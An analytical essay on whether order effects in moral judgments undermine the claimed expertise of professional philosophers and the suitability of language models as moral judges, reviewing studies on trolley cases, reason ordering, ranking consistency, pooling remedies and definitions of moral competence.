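An order effect could reflect learning. Judging Push might make someone notice that Switch also involves killing, and a harsher verdict on Switch would then be an improvement. This is plausible for a newcomer but less so for an ethicist who has taught both cases for years. The experiments can't fully rule out learning, because people who saw Switch first had already rated it before they reached Push. A fairer test would have philosophers read both cases before rating either, as Lombrozo did with lay people.

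Rini finds the results puzzling for a different reason. In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, written before the 2015 study came out, she points out that philosophers already know these cases. They could simply report the opinion they formed years ago, and today's order shouldn't change a remembered opinion. This would be so even if their original opinion was biased. Since order did have an effect, something else must explain why some philosophers didn't give their usual answer. She considers four possibilities:

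- They weren't really experts, or had never met the cases.
- They answered too quickly to recognise them.
- They had never formed an opinion, and the questionnaire forced them to choose.
- They had formed opinions, but those opinions change from one occasion to another.

Only the last threatens the expertise defence, and in Rini's view only if the philosophers don't realise that their opinions are unstable. She relies on John Rawls's idea of a considered judgment, which a person makes attentively, confidently and consistently over time. Philosophers who know that they waver about Switch can avoid basing a theory on their judgments about it. Some evidence suggests that people can tell which of their judgments are unstable. In an experiment by Jennifer Cole Wright, order had less effect on the judgments in which lay participants were more confident.

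The 2015 study addresses much of this. Most of the philosophers knew the cases, half of the participants were made to slow down, and those who claimed stable opinions were no less affected by order. Only 40% of the philosophers claimed a stable opinion on the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, so many seem to have been willing to withhold that claim, even if professionals don't like to admit that their opinions are unstable. The small subgroups are a more serious weakness than any such reluctance.

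Rini's proposed test is still better. Researchers would ask the same philosophers about the same cases at two different times, let them answer "no settled view", and record their confidence. Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared different people on a single occasion, so they could only infer that an individual's verdict would have changed. They also say they would still expect order to stop mattering at some level of expertise. They doubt, for example, that Thomson herself would treat Push and Switch alike in one order and differently in the other.

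Rini also separates having better intuitions from making better use of them. Philosophers could have the second kind of expertise however often order affects their judgments of single cases, because a philosopher writing a book can reread the cases, try them in another order and answer critics. The 2012 result about principles was the main evidence against this kind of expertise, but it did not reappear, so the question remains open. In the discussion below his article, Schwitzgebel adds that he and Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and saw no strong relationship between the order in which an author presents the cases and the author's final view.

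Order might nevertheless influence a whole field over decades. In the same discussion, the philosopher Mike Otsuka quotes a conjecture from his own work about the Loop case, in which the side track leads back to the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the one person on that track. Many moral philosophers think it permissible to turn the trolley in Loop, but they met the case in an article that had first discussed Switch. Otsuka suspects that they might have thought it impermissible if they had first met a looping case alongside Push. Lay people's responses give the idea some support. In figures that Demaree-Cotton takes from Liao and colleagues, after reading Push, 56% denied that turning the trolley in Loop was permissible, compared with 34% after reading Switch. Philosophers could not correct for this by rereading their own arguments, because everyone trained on the same literature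 would have met the cases in the same order.

Egler and Ross (2018), in *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, think that the expertise defence can partly succeed if it distinguishes between the practices involved in philosophical inquiry. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think philosophical training helps people acquire it, but they disagree about what it is. Their confidence is weak evidence that they have this expertise, since people who claimed expertise in 2015 did no better on the trolley cases.

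### Other biases

If training protects philosophers against some irrelevant influences, trolley cases may understate their expertise. Tobia and colleagues tested whether moral judgments depend on who acts in the story. In one case, a captain will kill twenty captives unless a visitor, either "you" or "Jim", shoots one of them. In the other, Switch, either "you" or "John" could divert the trolley. The undergraduates' figures for Switch come from an earlier study by Nadelhoffer and Feltz.

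| Judgment | Undergraduates, "you" | Undergraduates, someone else | Philosophers, "you" | Philosophers, someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting one captive is obligatory | 19% | 53% | 36% | 9% |
| Diverting the trolley is permissible | 65% | 90% | 89% | 64% |

Changing whether the dilemma was about Jim or "you" affected philosophers' judgments about as much as undergraduates', but in the opposite direction. Tobia and colleagues conclude that philosophers' intuitions are different from undergraduates' but not better. They accept that their results don't challenge a defence that claims expertise only for ethicists, since they surveyed philosophers of all kinds. Demaree-Cotton objects that the change may be morally relevant, because people know more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's.

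A bigger problem is that the samples were small. Only 62 philosophers judged the captives case and 49 judged the trolley case. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later tested for the same bias in a much larger study and found no significant effect in either ethicists or lay people. The original result is therefore now only weak evidence against philosophers' moral expertise.

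Horvath and Wiegmann tested four other biases in the same study. Across all five scenarios, framing influenced both groups. The effect was somewhat smaller for ethicists, but that difference could be due to chance. Ethicists were clearly susceptible to one bias, responding differently when outcomes were described as deaths rather than as lives saved. In another scenario, lay people were less willing to divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman when the question mentioned the fisherman's death instead of the swimmers' rescue. Ethicists showed no significant effect there, which Horvath and Wiegmann count as a genuine advantage.

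That advantage is uncertain. An effect can be significant in one group and not in the other even if the groups don't reliably differ, and Wiegmann concedes that the lay result would no longer be significant after correcting for the testing of five biases. The study also can't show whether ethicists resist order effects, because everyone saw the five scenarios in the same order.

Even if the shark result holds up, Horvath and Wiegmann call it "cold comfort" for the expertise defence. Philosophers can't tell by reflection alone which biases their training protects them from. They would need an experiment for each bias, but the defence was supposed to let them rely on their intuitions without experiments.

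## Does order sensitivity disqualify a language model as a moral judge?

The argument against models has the same form as the one against philosophers:

1. A competent moral judge's verdict does not depend on the order in which the same material arrives.
2. Language models' verdicts do depend on it.
3. So language models are not competent moral judges.

The second premise is true of many models, at least for the order of answer options and of reasons. The first is too strong, because an earlier case can be a good reason to change a later verdict. It would also disqualify philosophers and most other people. It is more plausible that order should rarely decide a competent judge's verdict, and almost never in a clear case. Under this weaker premise, order sensitivity alone doesn't disqualify a model, but it makes a single verdict on a close case hard to trust.

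### How many verdicts must be wrong?

When Tennant and colleagues swapped the positions of a reason for acting and a reason against it, the advice reversed in as many as 22.3% of cases. If every case has one right answer, one verdict in each reversed pair is wrong, so at least 11% of the verdicts from the model with that rate were wrong, averaged over the two orders. Chance probably caused some of the reversals, but the bound still holds because it includes wrong verdicts whatever their cause.

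The other 77.7% of cases got the same advice in both orders, and that advice could be correct in every case or wrong in every case. The true error rate could therefore be anything from 11% to 89%.

Some moral questions may also have no single right answer. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that this is often true where reasonable people disagree. A reversal between two acceptable answers is not an error. If a share *n* of the cases have more than one acceptable answer, and as many reversals as possible fall on those cases, the bound drops to (22.3% − *n*)/2. That is about 6% when *n* is 10%, and zero once *n* reaches 22.3%. Tennant and colleagues took their dilemmas from a collection of cases on which reasonable people could disagree, so the bound for them may well be zero.

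Few researchers test models with this possibility in mind. Of the 69 evaluations that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 52 compared the model's verdict with a reference answer and 28 tested consistency. Only 10 checked whether the verdict fell within a reasonable range.

A model that reverses itself between two acceptable answers is still at fault if it presents each one too confidently. If reporting a colleague and keeping quiet are both defensible, the model should say so, rather than firmly recommend reporting him in one order and firmly advise against it in the other. Order sensitivity is also worse when the model's judgments have power over people. Someone asking for private advice may not mind that a friend would have been told the opposite. But two patients who need the same kidney can fairly object if the result depended on whose details a clerk typed first, especially if the clerk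 knew the order mattered.

### When should an earlier case matter?

Horne and Livengood (2017) argue in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* that the principle behind the first premise is ambiguous. On one reading, experiments show the effect, but the principle is false. On the other, the evidence for the effect is weak, and the principle would also discredit deliberation, testimony, memory and perception, which are sensitive to order in the same sense.

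A judge that learns something from Push and then judges Switch more harshly is responding to a reason. Philosophers revise their views like this on purpose. In reflective equilibrium, the method that Rawls described, a person adjusts principles and verdicts on cases until they fit each other. The philosopher Seth Lazar applies the idea to models in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*. He wants a model to treat an apparent contradiction between two of its past judgments as something to resolve, rather than stick to both.

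A simple test can separate this kind of learning from mere order. Once a judge has seen all the cases, its verdicts should be the same whatever order they came in:

1. Present Push and then Switch in one session, and Switch and then Push in another, asking for a verdict after each case.
2. When the model has seen both, ask for its final verdict on each case. Use a separate copy of the conversation for each question, so that neither answer can influence the other.
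3. Compare the final verdicts between the two orders.

Suppose a model accepts Switch 80% of the time before it has seen Push and 60% of the time afterwards. If it accepts Switch 60% of the time after seeing both dilemmas, whichever came first, Push had the same effect in either position, as it should if the model learned from it. If the final rate is 80% when Switch came first and 60% when Push came first, the order affected the model's final judgment.

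For evidence about facts, order independence follows from probability theory. *The Structure of Sequential Updating* (Sarnoff, 2025) describes it as one implication of Bayes' rule and tests a second, prior sufficiency, which says that a person's latest belief should contain everything that past information has to contribute. The equivalent for a moral judge would be that if two conversations have led a model to the same overall view, it should give the same verdict on the next case in both.

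Nobody seems to have run the three-step test on a model with moral dilemmas. Tennant and colleagues ran a similar test with reasons instead of dilemmas, in which a simulated user gave both reasons before asking for advice. All four models still favoured the reason in the later message. Learning can't justify that result, because the models had received the same reasons by the time they gave advice, whichever came first.

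Passing the test would not show that the influence was good. A gruesome but irrelevant story might lower approval of Switch by the same amount wherever it appeared. To rule this out, a researcher could replace Push with such a story and check that it leaves verdicts on Switch unchanged.

Order sensitivity does not always disqualify a judge. A judge who decides that Push and Switch must get the same verdict can accept both or reject both, and the first verdict may determine which. If both positions are reasonable, the order has only affected which of two acceptable views the judge adopts. A careful judge would still reconsider the first verdict before applying it to the second case.

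Courts go further and openly let order matter, since an earlier decision binds later ones. They do this because people plan around past decisions and because similar cases should get similar treatment. Neither reason applies to a dilemma that a user happened to mention ten minutes ago. Different users mention different dilemmas, so a model that treated these as precedents would judge the same case less consistently across users. Letting an earlier case influence a judgment is easier to justify when the case belongs to a set of precedents shared by all users.

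### What a model can do that a philosopher can't

Professional philosophers show order effects too, so anyone who accepts the strict first premise must also disqualify them as moral judges. But matching philosophers on trolley cases is a modest achievement for a model. Lazar notes that people's incoherence does less harm because institutions hold them to account and other people enforce norms informally. Also, unlike philosophers, who disagree with one another, every copy of a model has the same bias.

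Carryover from earlier cases is easier to remove for a model than for a philosopher, because the model can judge Switch in a new session, while the philosopher can't forget having read Push. Even in a new session, the order of the options and of the reasons within the case can still affect the verdict. The model also loses any chance to learn from other cases, or to notice that two similar people have received different treatment. So a verdict from a new session isn't automatically better. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, models chose a lottery for the kidney less often when asked in isolation, but the results don't show which format led to sounder judgment.

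The other remedy is to have the model judge the material in every order and pool the results. The example below uses a scale from −1 (don't act) to +1 (act). It assumes that whichever reason comes last moves the score by 0.3 towards the side it supports. It also assumes that the model leans towards action by 0.4 in every order, perhaps because the user's description makes acting sound attractive.

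| Case | Sound score | Reason for acting last | Reason against acting last | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.6 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| B | −0.2 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| C | +0.2 | +0.9 | +0.3 | +0.6 |

Before pooling, the verdict reverses in two of the three cases, and two of the six verdicts are wrong. Pooling removes every reversal and corrects case A. But case B, which the model got right in one order, is now wrong every time. The error rate stays at one in three because averaging cancels the effect of which reason comes last, but not the model's bias towards action.

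Even the pull of the last reason averages out only if it is equally strong in both directions. For Claude Opus 4.6, a late reason against acting had the clearer effect, so averaging its two scores would leave some of that negative shift. Pooling all the orders also becomes impractical for long series. Ten cases can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, so a researcher would have to sample some of them at random.

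Lazar asks whether a model is incompetent if its single answers vary but its repeated answers converge, or whether the combined result is its true answer. He expects repeated sampling to produce a fairly coherent moral agent soon, while single answers still vary a good deal. In practice, the evaluation should cover the kind of answer people receive. A hospital that runs every case in both orders and combines the scores should evaluate the combined score. Someone chatting with the same model gets one answer in one order, and the combined score doesn't measure how reliable that answer is.

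### Stable and wrong

A language model can be unaffected by order and still be wrong. A judge that rejected every action, for example, would show no order effect but would be wrong about every permissible action. In the experiments by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, extra training halved how often the model's judgments flipped with order, but it did not make them any sounder.

The same researchers also measured how often verdicts that stay the same in both orders are right. They had two Gemma models choose the better of two short arguments in 15,000 pairs, showing each pair in both orders, and compared the choices with human quality ratings. The smaller model chose the same argument both times in 66.5% of pairs, and the larger one in 89.3%. Of these stable choices, 78.5% and 80.4% respectively agreed with the human ratings, so about a fifth were wrong by that standard. The standard is imperfect,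 since people barely preferred one argument in some pairs. Where their preference was strongest, 93% to 95% of the stable choices agreed with it. The models also judged arguments rather than actions.

The larger model reversed its choice in 16.6% of the pairs that people found nearly equal, but in only 2.6% of those with a clear winner. This suggests that a reversal by that model is a useful sign of a close call, and software could pass such cases to a person instead of averaging out the disagreement. The smaller model's rates were 35.1% and 22.7%, so its reversals are a much weaker sign.

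### Do the verdicts form a ranking?

Several verdicts can be impossible to defend together even if none is clearly wrong. If a judge finds betrayal worse than theft and theft worse than insult, it should find betrayal worse than insult. This property is called transitivity, and without it no ranking of wrongs can explain the judge's choices.

*Do large language models rank moral values?*, by Katelyn Wasson and colleagues, tests five models for it. The models read pairs of one-sentence wrongs and chose the worse one. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or physical care, which makes 21 pairs. The researchers used six sets of wrongs, from more to less severe, and presented every pair in both orders. This gave 60 sets of choices, which they compared with three standards:

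| Standard | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| The model favours one ranking in every pair, however slightly | 36 of 60 |
| The model favours one ranking with at least 90% probability in every pair | 8 of 60 |
| The choices could come from a mixture of several rankings | 13 of 60 |

The first result is better than it looks, because a model that chose at random for each pair would produce a consistent ranking of seven principles only 0.24% of the time. The choices therefore had a lot of structure, though that structure was seldom firm.

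That structure often changed with the order of presentation. Swapping the two wrongs in every pair changed the ranking, or the way the verdicts failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons (87%). One changed verdict among 21 is enough to alter a ranking, so this figure may make the effect look larger than it is. If each verdict had an independent 9% chance of changing, about 87% of the comparisons would differ. But some of the changes were large. In one set, Grok 4.1 ranked violations of physical care worst in one order and second-mildest in the other, and 18 of its 21 pairwise verdicts reversed.

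A model can also give transitive answers without holding any moral view. Suppose the researchers always list the principles in the same order, so that fairness comes before loyalty whenever the two are compared. A model that always picks the first option will then produce a perfectly transitive ranking, and it will produce the reverse ranking when the researchers swap the order within each pair. Wasson and colleagues accept that transitivity is necessary for weighing values but not sufficient.

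Their most important result for the pooling remedy is what they call an aggregation artifact. When they averaged each model's choices over both orders and all six levels of severity, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets, so someone who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that these models applied a stable hierarchy of values. This is a good reason to publish the separate results. It is a weaker objection to pooling two orders of the same pair, because the averages also combined different wrongs, and a model might reasonably rank a serious betrayal and a trivial one differently.

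The researchers ran all five models without reasoning because they needed the probabilities of the first word of the answer. Models that reason before answering may do better.

A model can also contradict itself when it is instructed to follow a single moral theory. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested three small open models on deontology (which judges acts by rules), utilitarianism (by results) and virtue ethics (by character). For each theory and scenario, a model answered three differently framed questions. The researchers translated the answers into formal logic with help from Gemini, then checked each pair for contradictions. The contradiction rate ranged from almost zero to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario.

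The 78% is the worst result, not a typical one. High rates are also easy to reach with three answers, because if one differs from the other two, two of the three pairs already contradict each other. The questions raised slightly different moral tensions, so some of the differences between answers may have been appropriate. The study is evidence that small models apply a theory unevenly, but it doesn't isolate the effect of order, and the largest of its three models has only about 20 billion parameters.

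Larger models have a milder version of the problem even when researchers balance the order. Lazar describes an experiment with 100 "ladders", each made up of seven versions of a statement, from least to most desirable. A model compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each, with the order reversed in half of the runs. A more desirable version should win more often. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, compared with 10% for a model without chat training. Some of the failures may be noise, since 20 runs give only a rough estimate of how often a statement wins. The result still suggests that incoherence has other sources besides order effects.

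### What is moral competence?

Whether order sensitivity disqualifies a model depends on what a moral judge has to be able to do. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if its answers are morally appropriate, and it is competent if it gives those answers because of the morally relevant considerations. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a magazine from co-author Joshua May's university, they want researchers to change many details of a scenario, some relevant and some not, and see which ones change the answer. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference.

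On this account, the order of the material is as irrelevant as the day of the week, so order sensitivity is direct evidence against competence. But competence also requires sensitivity to what does matter, and the models in Tennant and colleagues' experiment did fairly well on that requirement, since relevant new facts changed their advice far more than irrelevant remarks did. May himself doubts that current models are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

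According to Wasson and colleagues, Haas and colleagues also hold that a model with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments. Some variation in verdicts is then desirable, but it should depend on the commitments of the people concerned, and the order of two sentences carries no information about those.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) divides competence into five abilities: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighting them, saying why they matter, reaching an overall judgment, and recognising what further information is needed. About 590 people compared answers from six models and lay people on 12 standard cases. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any ability, and four did better at identifying the relevant features. On 12 new cases that buried those features among irrelevant details, three of the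 six models did worse than lay people at identifying them. Professional philosophers did no better than lay people on any of the five abilities.

The comparison was fairly demanding for the models because the researchers used the best human answer to each case. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may not share their weakness with irrelevant detail. Lazar, who worked on the study, reports that in a later test with 1,000 cases, irrelevant material no longer stopped models from finding the relevant features.

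The five abilities help locate the fault behind an order effect. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) used the same collection of dilemmas as Tennant and colleagues and asked models to list criteria for a good analysis of each case, as philosophers had done. The lists from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84% to 89% of the content of the philosophers' lists. Models that reverse their advice can therefore be good at finding the relevant considerations, which suggests that the fault lies in weighing them.

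Listing considerations is also the easier task. A model with 3 billion parameters covered 81% of them, but its full analyses met only 54% of the philosophers' criteria. To test whether weighing causes the order effect, a researcher could use the second question from Kilov and colleagues, in which the model assigns weights that add up to 100, and compare the weights when the reasons come in opposite orders.

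The best-known evidence in favour of models as moral judges is *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), but it doesn't test order or context effects. The study compared advice from GPT-4o with advice by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Scientific American reported that the 900 raters found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the comparison covered 50 dilemmas, and the two did not differ significantly in how nuanced their advice seemed.

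An adviser's wording can affect how expert it seems. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* raises this objection to a similar study, in which people compared answers by GPT-4 and undergraduates. Ratings like these also can't detect an order effect, because each rater sees only one piece of advice per dilemma. A model that recommends reporting a colleague when the reasons come in one order, and keeping quiet when they come in the other, could get high ratings for both answers. In a harder test, raters would see both answers, learn that only the order of the reasons had changed, and say whether they would still trust the adviser.
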